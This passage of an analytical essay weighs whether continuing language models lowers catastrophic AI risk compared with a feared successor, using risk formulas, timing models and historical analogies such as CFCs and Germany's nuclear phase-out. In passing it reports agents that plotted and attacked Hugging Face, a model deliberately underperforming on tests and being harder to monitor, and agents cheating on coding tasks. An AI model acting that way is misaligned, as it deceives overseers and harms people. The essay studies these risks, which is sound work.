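| Continue it and restrict the successor | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 10.7% |
| Restrict both | 0 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 6.0% |

The bottom row suggests an objection to the third policy. If governments can hold the successor to 20% while language models go ahead, perhaps they can do so while also restricting language models, which would be safer. The best reply is that companies and customers might accept limits on the successor only if they can keep language models. If restricting both would leave *q* above about 0.36, the third policy has the lower risk.

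Limits on the successor would be expensive but could be worth a lot. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified. The third policy cuts the risk by 5.7 points compared with the better of the two original outcomes for continuing.

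It is less certain that *q* would stay at 0.2. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and gives separate thresholds for how bad a catastrophe must look before a country pauses, depending on whether its rival also pauses or keeps racing. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that an agreement can weaken with time. In his illustrative scenario, a country six months behind at the start of a pause would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Two years later it would need less than six months, because both sides have kept adding chips. With less time to catch a cheat, the countries need more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Someone using the third policy's 10.7% should therefore say how long the restriction has to last.

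### Which input matters most

Point for point, *c* has the largest effect. In the case where continuing gives 16.4%, raising *c* by one percentage point adds 0.88 points to the total, compared with 0.38 for *s* and less than 0.29 for *q*. But people may be much less sure of *q*, so how uncertain each input is matters as well as how much a one-point change in it affects the total.

The next table varies one input at a time over an invented range and keeps the others at *c* = 0.05, *s* = 0.30 and, for the continuing policy, *q* = 0.4. For the restricting policy, *q* stays at 0.6. Each result is the risk of continuing minus the risk of restricting, so a negative number means that continuing is less risky.

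| Input | Range | Result at the low end | Result at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.02 to 0.10 | −4.2 points | +2.8 points |
| q if the present technology continues | 0.2 to 0.7 | −7.3 points | +7.0 points |
| s under both policies | 0.10 to 0.50 | +2.8 points | −6.0 points |

Varying any input across its range can reverse the decision, and *q* affects the result most. A more dangerous successor strengthens the case for continuing here, because displacing it prevents more harm. If the successor risk is below about 23%, continuing is the worse choice, even though it still cuts *q* from 0.6 to 0.4.

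The analyst has to use the same *s* for both policies in each calculation, to avoid comparing a world where the successor is mild with one where it is deadly. Separate ranges for each policy would be 6% to 30% for restricting and 8.8% to 24% for continuing. Partly because they mix such worlds, these ranges overlap almost completely and make it look impossible to choose between the policies.

### Deciding with ranges

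Someone unsure whether *q* is 0.4 or 0.7 can use the average of the two, weighted by how probable she thinks each is, because total risk is linear in *q* if *q* is independent of the other inputs. This average is below the break-even value of 0.46 if she gives *q* = 0.4 a probability of at least 81%. Being only "fairly confident" that language models delay the successor is therefore not enough to justify preferring them.

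Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a successor that is easy to build might both arrive sooner and improve too fast for anyone to control. Suppose continuing is equally likely to lead to a world where q = 0.2 and s = 0.10 or one where q = 0.6 and s = 0.50. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.30, but the successor's contribution before multiplying by 0.95 rises from 12% to (2% + 30%) / 2 = 16%. The total rises from 16.4% to 20.2%, which makes restriction preferable.

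If nobody can assign probabilities, policies can instead be compared by their regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best choice would have been. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) compares rules for dividing a laboratory's computing power across 13 possibilities for how safety research might work, and chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. In the example here, restricting has a regret of 1.6 points if *q* is 0.4, while continuing has a regret of 7 points if *q* is 0.7, so the method favours restricting. Whoever decides which values to include has a lot of influence over the result, since adding *q* = 0.2 would raise the worst regret of restricting to 7.3 points and make the method favour continuing.

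A stricter test requires a policy to work at every parameter value the analyst can't rule out. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this test to promises to cap both the monthly danger from AI and the delay to its development. Whether both promises can be kept depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In the paper's scenario, no rule can keep both unless productivity is at least 57% of the central value, and one rule is known to work at 69%. For the choice about language models, passing the test would require ruling out any *q* above 0.46, which present evidence can't do.

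### When the successor is only delayed

A lower *q* means the successor is less likely to arrive within the period, but it may still arrive afterwards. If it is certain to come eventually, restriction has a long-run risk of 30% and continuing has one of 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.30) = 33.5%. Delay alone therefore has no benefit in this case. Continuing breaks even only if *s* falls from 30% to about 26% during the delay, so the value of a delay depends on how people use it.

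Most published models of AI timing are about how long to wait for a single technology, usually superintelligence. They differ mainly in their estimates of what is lost by waiting.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts the deaths that better medicine might have prevented. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives a longer life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone. On these assumptions, this holds for any *x* below about 97%.

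His next model allows people to wait. The risk starts at p₀, and safety research removes a fraction *g* of what remains each year. Writing r = −ln(1 − g), with annual death rates of m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it, the best time to launch is

t\* = (1/r) × ln( p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) )

or immediately, if this comes out negative. With p₀ = 30%, the value of *s* used above, and research that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about four and a half years. If research removes only 1% a year, waiting gains too little and the best choice is to launch at once. If it removes 90% a year, the work is soon done and the best delay is about a year and a half. At 10% a year, the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 19%, a level that few people would call safe.

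In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people already alive. In a note to the forum version, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says he has set aside the goal of minimising existential risk. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* measures existential risk directly, and its result is much more favourable to delay. It starts from a guess that superintelligence would have carried a 50% risk in 2022 and that each year of research removes one percentage point. Continuing dangers such as asteroids and nuclear war add only about 0.003 points a year. Its strongest argument for acceleration extends Bostrom's point about building superintelligence before nanotechnology to other dangerous technologies.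 The paper puts the risk from engineered pandemics and other future technologies at about 8% this century, close to its figure for AI. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 points a year, so a year's delay still removes about twelve times as much risk as it adds. Acceleration would be safer only if those dangers were concentrated in the next few years or safety research progressed much more slowly.

Gan's paper on risk ceilings has no single moment of launch. Danger comes partly from each step to a stronger model and partly from every month that people use the current one. A short pause reduces the total risk if

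m × A > w

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained per month, *A* is the danger still ahead, and *w* is the monthly danger of standing still. His scenario lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure he takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present as an estimate. A pause with the usual amount of safety research helps at the start but does harm from about month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and little of the danger is still ahead.

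Continuing to use the current technology becomes riskier over time for language models too, because *c* grows the longer people depend on them. If 5% covers five years of use, and people must rely on the current models for ten years to avoid the successor, *c* is nearly 10%. With q = 0.4, the total is then 20.6%, which is worse than restriction.

Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, the best time is the beginning, because safety knowledge gained early protects every later model. Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. Gan's calculation partly supports a later pause under similar assumptions. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge stops being useful,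 the best time for a year-long pause moves from the start to month nine. These assumptions also make it less likely that work on language models will make a different successor safe, because much of the useful learning would have to wait for the successor itself.

People also disagree about whether the first success ends the danger. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a two-year pause by both leading countries leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish can protect everyone, but a 79% chance if the second country's project continues to completion with its own dangers. An advocate who expects safe AGI built from language models to prevent a dangerous successor is making the first assumption, and should explain how.

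None of these models includes two competing kinds of AI where one changes the other's chance of arriving. They can help estimate how fast *s* falls, but they don't give a value for *q*. Also, *q* and *s* may not be separate. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make it safer or more dangerous depending on the size of the market.

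### Benefits, linked failures and smaller harms

Counting benefits can completely reverse the ranking by safety. It does so with Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years, assuming that only the successor could deliver the longer lives and that a catastrophe kills everyone at once. Restricting language models then gives a life expectancy of 604 years. Continuing them gives 395 years if *q* falls to 0.4 and 663 if it rises to 0.7, while the third policy gives 217. The third policy would look far better if language models could deliver the same medicine themselves. How much risk such gains can justify also depends on attitudes to risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner who is more than moderately averse to risk accepts very little chance of extinction, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

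Restricting language models would not reduce *c* to zero, either. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise models in which stagnation is perfectly safe, on the grounds that risky technologies already exist and further progress can produce protection against them. If restriction left a 2% risk from existing systems, the total risk under restriction would be 19.6% and the break-even *q* would rise from 0.46 to 0.51.

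In the formula, *s* must also be the successor's risk in worlds that have survived the present technology. The same weakness, such as poor methods for controlling AI systems' goals, might cause a catastrophe with either technology. In the extreme case, the successor would have destroyed every world that language models destroy. The total risk of continuing with q = 0.4 is then the successor's 12%, instead of 16.4%. Linked failures favour continuing, because some of the catastrophes that language models cause would have happened anyway.

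The formula leaves out harms short of catastrophe. It counts the attack on Hugging Face as zero, and would do so however many similar attacks occurred, although people might reasonably restrict a technology because of such harms alone. These incidents can also change the formula's inputs. They might frighten governments into preparing for the successor, which would lower *s*, or persuade investors that something else is a better investment than language models, which would raise *q*.

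## How similar arguments turned out for other technologies

Nobody has yet seen one kind of advanced AI replace another, so calculations about such a change rely on invented figures. For some older technologies, people accepted or rejected a comparative safety argument long enough ago that the results are partly known. Risk analysts call such a choice a risk-risk trade-off, because a measure that lowers one risk raises another. The four cases below are refrigerants, plastics, nuclear power and e-cigarettes. So few cases, picked for their different outcomes, can't show how often these arguments succeed, but they show which premises tend to fail.

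### Refrigerants that were safe in the kitchen

Before 1930, refrigerators used toxic gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride or sulfur dioxide, and the magazine *Invention & Technology* (2010) calls the machines "extremely dangerous". Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors, wanted a better gas for the company's Frigidaire refrigerators. In his radio talk *Twice in a Lifetime*, he recalled that the gas must not burn, poison or irritate people, and should not be expensive. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, he also wanted it to have the good thermal properties of the old gases, and he gave the problem to the chemist Thomas Midgley in early 1930.

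According to Invention & Technology, Midgley's team tested each candidate refrigerant for boiling point, flammability, toxicity and other properties. They found dichlorodifluoromethane, later called Freon, which led to a class of similar compounds, the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs).

The comparison was right about the hazards in Kettering's specification. The International Institute of Refrigeration's catalogue entry for *Siebzig Jahre Sicherheit. Freon-Kältemittel* (1999), a history of the Freon era, describes plant safety over those 70 years as excellent. The entry also says that the gas's effect on the ozone layer ended its use.

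CFCs barely react with anything near the ground, which is largely why they don't burn or poison people. It is also why they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Tests of flammability and toxicity could not have revealed this harm, and chemists did not propose the mechanism until 1974. Scientists had established the damage by the late 1980s, according to *Freon*, an entry in CAMEO, a museum database of materials.

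The comparison assumed that people would otherwise use the old gases. That was reasonable for refrigerators, but according to CAMEO, manufacturers also put CFCs in aerosol cans, solvents and cleaning fluids, where sulfur dioxide was hardly the alternative. A memoir of Midgley, hosted online by the National Academy of Sciences (2024), praises the compounds as nontoxic and indispensable in air-conditioning. It also says that during the Second World War they were needed so urgently to disperse insect repellents that they were not generally available as refrigerants. A calculation based on the number of refrigerators would have badly underestimated CFC emissions.

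Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out CFCs. The ozone layer is recovering, though scientists don't expect it to return to its 1980 state over Antarctica until the 2060s. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments are now phasing those down too.

### One bisphenol for another

Specialists call it a regrettable substitution when a replacement turns out to be about as harmful as the original, or worse. The standard example is bisphenol A (BPA), which is used in some hard plastics and resins and interferes with hormones. Rochester (2015) explained in *Bisphenol A Substitutes* that growing consumer concern led manufacturers to use alternatives. Many of these were close chemical relatives of BPA, and products containing them could still be labeled "BPA free".

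Shoppers who chose a BPA-free product assumed it was safer than one with BPA. Rochester and Bolden (2015), in *Bisphenol S and F*, tested this assumption with a systematic review of research on the two main substitutes, BPS and BPF. Most of the studies they found examined hormonal activity, in animals and in laboratory preparations such as cells. The substitutes mimicked or blocked the same sex hormones as BPA, with potency of the same order of magnitude. Some studies also found changes in organ weights and reproductive measures. Rochester and Bolden concluded that BPS and BPF are as hormonally active as BPA.

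One chemical can be several times weaker than another and still be of "the same order of magnitude," and hormonal activity in an experiment doesn't prove illness at the doses people absorb. But both cautions also apply to BPA, so they don't support the claim that the substitutes were safer. Products already contained BPS, yet the review also found that nobody had studied how the body processes it, according to the Food Packaging Forum's summary, *Systematic review of BPS and BPF* (2015).

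The first premise failed here, as it did for CFCs, but the mistake was much less excusable because BPS could have been checked with the same tests that had raised concern about BPA, whereas nobody in 1930 knew the chemistry needed to predict ozone loss. The similarity between BPA and BPS should also have been a warning. Manufacturers like close relatives of a chemical because their similar structure does the same job in the plastic, but that structure may well have the same effects in the body.

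### What replaced Germany's nuclear power

In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government shut down eight of the country's seventeen nuclear reactors. Two more closed by 2017. Supporters of the closures wanted to avoid an accident and the problem of storing waste, and they expected renewable energy to fill the gap. Opponents made the comparative safety argument that Germany should keep its reactors because coal would replace them and would kill more people.

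Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what replaced the output of the closed reactors. They could not observe a Germany that had kept its reactors, so they trained a machine-learning model on about 4.5 million hourly records from power plants and cross-border connections to predict each plant's output from demand, weather, fuel costs and the availability of other plants. They then ran the model twice for 2010 to 2017, once with the closures and once with the closed reactors still running at an average of 80% of capacity.

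*The Unintended Consequences*, Winters's infographic for an engineering society, gives matching figures, and the table is based on them. One terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. Negative imports mean Germany exported more than it imported.

| Source | TWh a year without closures | TWh a year with closures | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 139.4 | 86.2 | – |
| Hard coal | 89.8 | 118.3 | 905 |
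| Lignite (brown coal) | 154.3 | 160.4 | 155 |
| Gas | 31.6 | 39.8 | 73 |
| Oil | 10.7 | 11.1 | 9 |
| Net imports | −27.4 | −17.2 | – |
| Renewables and others | 175.8 | 175.8 | – |

Hard coal and lignite replaced about 65% of Germany's lost nuclear output. The extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, and hard coal accounted for nearly four-fifths of these deaths. The count leaves out deaths from pollution by foreign power plants that made up for Germany's lower exports.

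Jarvis and colleagues checked the death toll with a second method, which used pollution monitors near the plants. This gave a cost of $4.3 billion a year instead of $8.7 billion, or about 540 deaths a year at their figure of $7.9 million per life. They prefer the higher estimate because it covers more pollutants and models how pollution spreads, whereas the monitor method counted only people living within 20 km of a plant. The number of deaths is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two, even if the model is right about what replaced nuclear power.

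They put the total cost of the closures at $12.2 billion a year, including higher operating costs and climate damage. They put the benefit from lower accident risk and less waste at only $0.2 billion a year. By their calculation, the closures would break even only if keeping the reactors meant a one-in-three chance of a Fukushima-sized accident in Germany over 21 years. They cite an estimate that such an accident has a 50% chance of happening somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, which implies a chance of about 1% at most over the same 21 years.

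The later published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), put the social cost lower, at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. According to *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022), it used data up to 2019 and still found that coal and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

Defenders of the closures point to changes in electricity generation. In *10 years after Fukushima*, a report for the think tank Agora Energiewende, Graichen and Hein (2021) note that nuclear output fell by 76 TWh between 2010 and 2020 while renewable output rose by 150 TWh, and conclude that renewables made up for the loss twice over. Ramana and Delumeau (2020) observe that coal generation rose from 272 TWh in 2011 to 299 TWh in 2013, but had fallen to 241 TWh by 2018. Fraunhofer ISE's *One Year after the Nuclear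 Phase-Out in Germany* (2024) reports that in the twelve months after the last three reactors closed in April 2023, fossil generation fell by 26% and renewable generation rose by 14%, although Germany went from net exports of 21.3 TWh to net imports of 22.9 TWh.

The closures may still have caused deaths, because coal use can fall every year and still be higher than it would have been with the reactors running. Graichen and Hein accept that coal would have declined sooner if Germany had both kept its reactors and expanded renewables. But they doubt that renewables would have grown as quickly in that case. This is the strongest criticism, because the table's figures assume the same renewable output with and without the closures.

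Jarvis and colleagues tested that assumption by supposing that the closures led Germany to produce an extra 30 TWh of renewable electricity a year by the end of the period. This lowered the estimated annual cost of the closures from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. If the saving grew in proportion, the closures would have had to add about 200 TWh of renewable output a year to cancel the cost, more than the whole increase between 2010 and 2020. The criticism is therefore a good reason to lower the estimate, but probably not to conclude that the closures were a net benefit.

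Some estimates of the total death toll rest on much stronger assumptions about what replaced nuclear power. The preprint *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths. The campaign group WePlanet (2026) estimates 24,000, partly because it assumes that coal replaced 98% of the lost output until 2023. The evidence from Jarvis and colleagues indicates that this share is much too high.

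The reactor closures went wrong because existing wind and solar plants could not replace the lost electricity. They were already producing as much as the weather allowed, so the replacement had to come from plants with spare capacity, which in 2011 mostly burned coal or gas. Renewables could fill the gap only as fast as people built more of them.

### E-cigarettes and the 95% figure

In 2015 Public Health England, then a government agency, said that e-cigarettes were about 95% less harmful than smoking. The figure came from *Estimating the harms of nicotine-containing products using the MCDA approach* (Nutt, Phillips and colleagues, 2014), in which a panel of experts scored 12 products on 14 kinds of harm, seven to users and seven to other people. Drug Science, a British scientific charity, says the panel's members came from fields including pharmacology, toxicology, psychiatry and law.

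MCDA stands for multi-criteria decision analysis. The panel agrees a score *s* from 0 to 100 for each product on each kind of harm, and a weight *w* for how much that kind of harm matters. The weights add up to 1, and the product's overall score is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₄s₁₄

Nutt and colleagues reported that an expert panel scored cigarettes at 100 for harm, small cigars at 64 and pipes at 21. Every other nicotine product, including e-cigarettes, scored 15 or less. Public Health England based its estimate that e-cigarettes are around 95% less harmful than smoking on the panel's results for harm to users.

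Critics, including the medical journal *The Lancet*, objected that this was the opinion of a small group. The panel had no formal rule for choosing members, some of whom had links to industry, and there was little hard evidence on most of the harms for most products. The method produces a precise number even when the scores come from informed guesses rather than large trials.

These objections weaken the 95% figure more than the conclusion that vaping is less harmful than smoking. Suppose e-cigarettes should score 50 instead of 5 on one kind of harm with a weight of 20%. Their total would rise from 5 to 14, making them 86% less harmful than cigarettes instead of 95%. The panel would have to be badly wrong about most of the heavily weighted harms for vaping to be as dangerous as smoking. But the total leaves out any harm beyond the 14 kinds the panel scored, just as Kettering's specification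 left out ozone. People also have not vaped for long enough to reveal a disease that takes forty years to develop.

The 95% figure compares one person who vapes with one who smokes. The effect on a whole population depends on what the people who vape would otherwise have done. If smoking causes 100 units of harm per person and vaping causes 5, then 100 people who vape incur 500 units in total, the same as five people who smoke. Vaping therefore reduces total harm if more than five of the 100 would otherwise have smoked, and increases it if fewer would have. The break-even share always equals the relative harm, so if vaping were 20% as harmful as smoking, the threshold would be 20 of the 100.

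Suppose that 30 of the 100 would otherwise have smoked and the other 70 would have used no nicotine. If all 100 only vape, the harm falls from 3,000 units to 500. Now suppose that ten of the 70 go on from vaping to cigarettes, and that 15 of the 30 keep smoking as much as before while also vaping. There are now 25 smokers and 75 people who only vape, and the total harm is at least 2,875 units. Nearly all the benefit is gone, although vaping is as safe as before.

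E-cigarettes can therefore displace cigarettes among middle-aged smokers but not among teenagers who would never have smoked. Drug Science describes politicians around the world trying to restrict or ban e-cigarettes, an example of regulating new technologies more strictly than old ones. The arithmetic better supports policies that treat the two groups differently, such as helping smokers switch while preventing sales to children.

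### What carries over to AI

The history of CFCs suggests that anyone who counts readable reasoning or human-like behaviour as a safety advantage should also check whether that property could cause harm, particularly when millions of copies of a model are in use for purposes the original comparison did not cover. For example, language models' human-like cooperation may have been harmful in the Hugging Face attack.

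The bisphenol case shows the risk of choosing a technology by its name. A buyer who insists on a "language model" may get a system that learned much of its behaviour from reward, just as a buyer of a "BPA free" bottle may get one that contains BPS. Regulators can avoid this by testing for the property they care about. They should also repeat on the replacement every test that revealed a fault in the old system, especially when developers chose the replacement because it works in much the same way.

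Germany's experience is relevant to proposals to restrict language models because the designs that critics favour would not necessarily replace them. Bengio's Scientist AI and LeCun's planner have no products, so they have no spare capacity, like wind farms in 2011. Customers who lost access to the strongest models would probably turn first to older models, open models that anyone can download, or whatever the restriction failed to cover. The better designs could take over only as fast as people built them, though a restriction might speed that up by creating demand.

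As with vaping, the effect of language models on risk depends on what their users would otherwise have done. A company reduces risk if it uses a language model agent in place of a more dangerous reward-trained agent, but adds risk if it would otherwise have employed people or used ordinary software. Nearly all current users are in the second group, because the more dangerous agents are not on sale. Language models can still be worth promoting, but the benefit has to come later, through their effect on what developers build.

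In other respects, the older cases are much easier to assess. Power companies record output by the hour, and epidemiologists have estimated how many deaths a given amount of pollution causes. Even so, experts' estimates for the German closures differ by a factor of two or more. Researchers can similarly measure small failures of AI systems, such as how often an agent cheats on a coding task, but they have no record of catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of one. Tests of AI systems are also less reliable because a model such as GPT-6 Astra can deliberately underperform, whereas a refrigerant is as toxic in a laboratory as in a kitchen.

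People were already using coal, cigarettes and sulfur dioxide when they compared them with the alternatives, so the dangers were known, but the feared successor to language models has not been built. The four cases also provide little evidence about whether a current technology hastens the arrival of a more dangerous one. The closest parallel is vaping that leads a teenager to cigarettes, but that only adds a customer for an existing product, whereas language models might help researchers invent a new one.

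People could also correct most of these mistakes, though not undo all the harm. Manufacturers can reformulate a plastic within a few years. Germany can build more wind farms, but people have already died from the pollution. Correcting the CFC mistake took much longer. The international agreement came 57 years after Midgley began his search, and the ozone layer needs most of another century to recover. Correction was possible because the damage built up slowly and left scientists and governments able to act. A permanent loss of control over AI would not leave them able to act, so a comparative argument about AI needs a wider margin of safety to allow for overlooked hazards.

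## Finding and correcting bias toward the technology at hand

A wide margin of safety helps little if the estimates behind it are all biased in the same direction. Most of the numbers in a comparative argument about AI are judgements, and a small bias can decide the result. In the earlier example with risks of 5% and 30%, continuing with language models was the better policy only if it brought the successor's chance of arriving below 46%. If an analyst's unbiased estimate would be 48%, a bias that lowers it to 45% reverses the recommendation, and nobody could detect that bias from the number alone.

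### The pull of the existing option

People show status quo bias when they prefer an option, without good reason, because it is already in place. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, measured it with a questionnaire that 486 students at Boston University and Harvard answered in class. In one question, the student inherits money and chooses between shares in two companies, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some students read that they had inherited cash. Others read that much of the inheritance was already in one of the four investments and that moving it would cost almost nothing in tax or fees. Each student saw only one version of a question.

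In another question, students divided a road-safety budget between safer cars and safer highways. When the existing policy gave 70% to cars, 52% of students chose that split. Only 18% chose it when the question mentioned no existing policy, and 16% when a different split was the existing policy. Across all such questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results with two equations, where N is the share of people who choose an option when nothing is marked as the status quo:

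share if the option is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83N

share if another option is the status quo = 0.83N

The effect is as if 17% of people took the existing option and the rest chose as they otherwise would. Two equally popular options would split about 59 to 41 in favour of the existing one. With four equally popular options, the existing one would get about 38%, almost twice the 21% that each of the others would get. Its lead over each rival is 17 percentage points in both cases, but that lead is larger relative to the rival's share when there are four options. By the same formula, if 40% of a group would choose language models over a single rival when neither was described as the existing option, about 50% would choose them once they were established.

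These were hypothetical choices by unpaid students, and the existing option did significantly better, at a lenient 10% level, in 31 of 54 comparisons. But Harvard's own staff also tended to stick with their existing option when they chose health insurance. Among employees aged 42 to 51, 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980 had the long-established plan, compared with 23% of those who first enrolled in 1985 or 1986. Fewer than 4% of employees changed plans in a typical year. Some older employees may have had good reasons to stay, such as keeping a doctor they knew.

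Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with online samples of 311 and 316 Americans, after publishing their study plans. They found the bias in the questions about investments, jobs and, most strongly, safety budgets, but little or none in the choice of a car's colour. They also calculated that the original samples were too small to measure the effects precisely.

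The exception for car colour suggests that some of this "bias" is reasonable caution. Changing the colour costs nothing and has a predictable result, while someone changing jobs may have to move house and may dislike the new work. Replacing language models would also be expensive and uncertain, so an advocate can fairly count the expense and risk, but she should count each only once and put a number on it. A reader should be suspicious if she says "switching is risky" without an estimate, or if the same sentence would defend any technology already in use. Asking her whether she feels biased is a poor substitute for these checks, because Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students accepted that the group had shown the bias but doubted that they would have shown it themselves.

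### Stricter rules for newcomers

The law can build in a similar preference. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, argued that American regulators held new risks to a much harsher standard than old ones. Agencies usually regulated old risks by setting standards, for which they first needed evidence of harm, whereas the maker of a new product had to prove it was safe before it could be approved. In 1980, for example, the Supreme Court required the workplace safety agency to show that its limit on benzene, a chemical long used in industry, addressed a significant risk. The Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, could reject a new food additive because nobody had shown it to be safe.

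If the evidence on two equally dangerous products is inconclusive, this arrangement keeps the old one on sale and the new one off the market. Costs also favor the old product. Huber pointed out that a company won't seek approval for a completely safe pesticide if the tests cost $20 million and it expects to earn $19 million. In 1981, the Supreme Court upheld a standard for cotton dust. The agency that set it estimated that 15% of textile workers would still have a lung disease, but didn't set stricter limits because they would have threatened the industry.

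Huber thought the main cause was a belief in Congress that excluding a new risk is cheaper than cleaning up an old one. Factory owners, workers and customers complain when regulators restrict an existing product, but hardly anyone complains when they block a new one, because the people it would have helped don't know what they missed.

People apply this double standard in AI when they accept language models because there is no proof of harm, but demand proof of safety from Bengio's Predictor or LeCun's planner. The stricter demand is sometimes right, because a technology is easier to stop before people depend on it, and Huber's preference for judging risks after the harm is visible doesn't suit an irreversible catastrophe. His article is also a lawyer's argument from selected cases, and he did not measure how many injuries the two systems caused or prevented.

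In a later chapter, *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law*, Huber wrote that new technologies are on average safer than those they displace. Comparative safety arguments depend on the reverse. Even if he is right, an advocate of language models can argue that their successor is an exception. But she needs specific evidence about the successor, because newness alone doesn't count against it.

### Convenient comparators and personal stakes

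Advocates who compare language models only with the most frightening successor will exaggerate the danger, even if every estimate is honest. Suppose three possible successors each carry a 10% risk, and an analyst's estimate for each is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. The chance that at least one estimate is 15% is seven in eight, so the highest of the three will average 13.75%. The lowest, which an enthusiast for new designs might pick, will average 6.25%. The campaign group WePlanet similarly picked a frightening comparison when it assumed that coal had replaced almost all of Germany's lost nuclear output.

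One sign of this bias is a comparator that changes during the argument. For example, an advocate may describe the successor as brain-like AGI when discussing its danger, but as a slightly modified language model when discussing how soon it could arrive. The remedy is to settle on a list of serious alternatives first, then compare language models with each one.

Money and careers can influence both the estimates and the choice of comparator. Companies that sell language models would lose revenue if customers or governments decided that another design was safer, and researchers who have spent years on methods for overseeing language models would find some of their skills less useful. People who focus on other designs have stakes too. Investors and governments have given LeCun's and Bengio's organisations large sums to build alternatives, and a specialist in brain-like AGI has more influence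 if people expect it to arrive. A stake is a reason to check a claim, but doesn't show that it is false. Statements against the speaker's interest, such as OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, deserve more weight.

Christiano addressed this problem in the 2023 post where he defended language model agents. He argued that researchers should publish what they learn about such agents' abilities, and he had helped start the team whose findings were in question. After giving many reasons in favour, he admitted that it "may seem suspicious" that they all pointed the same way. He replied that this was no coincidence, because he had supported the project on the belief that such work did much more good than harm, and had not invented the reasons afterwards to justify it.

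His defence is a good reply to the charge of rationalising if he remembers the order of events correctly, and he pointed to posts from 2015 and 2016 in which he had described similar agents. But it doesn't address the bias that comes from who chooses to join a project. People who overestimate a project's value are more likely to join it, so its supporters will tend to overrate it even if none of them rationalises.

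Christiano gave readers other ways to check his reasoning. He listed downsides as well as benefits, and said he would become more sceptical if most people in some relevant community opposed publication. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the downsides. Bias would have to inflate that ratio at least fivefold to reverse his conclusion about publishing. His view on speeding up language model agents was more tentative and had no such margin.

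### How much current systems reveal about their successors

The evidence is also uneven, because researchers can study language models but not a successor that nobody has built. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, posted on LessWrong in December 2023, Thane Ruthenis argued that most of what researchers learn from current models is irrelevant to the systems people fear. Ruthenis starts from humans, the only known systems that can model the world in general and plan to change it. People deceive one another, and groups with slightly different values have fought bitterly. Ruthenis fears an AI with the same ability to plan, much greater intelligence and different values.

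He agreed with researchers who found no sign of hidden plotting in the language models of the time. They concluded from this that AGI would be safer than people had feared, while he concluded that language models were not on the way to becoming AGI. He thought the models' inability to plot made them safe but also kept them from doing anything revolutionary, so developers who removed the limit on capability would also remove the limit on danger.

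This leads him to warn that people may keep believing a technology is safe after it has changed. For example, a researcher might correctly conclude that language models are safe, then forget why. Later she finds a small design change that makes the models far more capable but also removes the property that made them safe. Because she still thinks of the system as a language model with a tweak, she doesn't look for the new danger.

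The Harvard employees' choices show how a familiar name can make a change easier to accept. Employees rarely moved to unfamiliar health plans, but when the long-established plan introduced a cheaper version, 466 people, about 5% of everyone enrolled, switched to it from the standard plan within a year. Some had good reason to switch, since the cheaper version still let them choose their own doctor. Similarly, people who would examine a "reward-trained agent" closely may accept more reward training in a product they still call a language model. The warning sign is a safety claim supported by evidence older than the latest important change to the system.

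Some of Ruthenis's stronger claims have held up better than others. He expected language models to remain safe even if developers made them 1,000 times larger, provided the training stayed the same. Developers changed the training, and some of the resulting agents planned for days and attacked Hugging Face, which fits his warning. But those agents wrote down much of their plotting, whereas he had imagined a schemer that hid its plotting deep inside the model.

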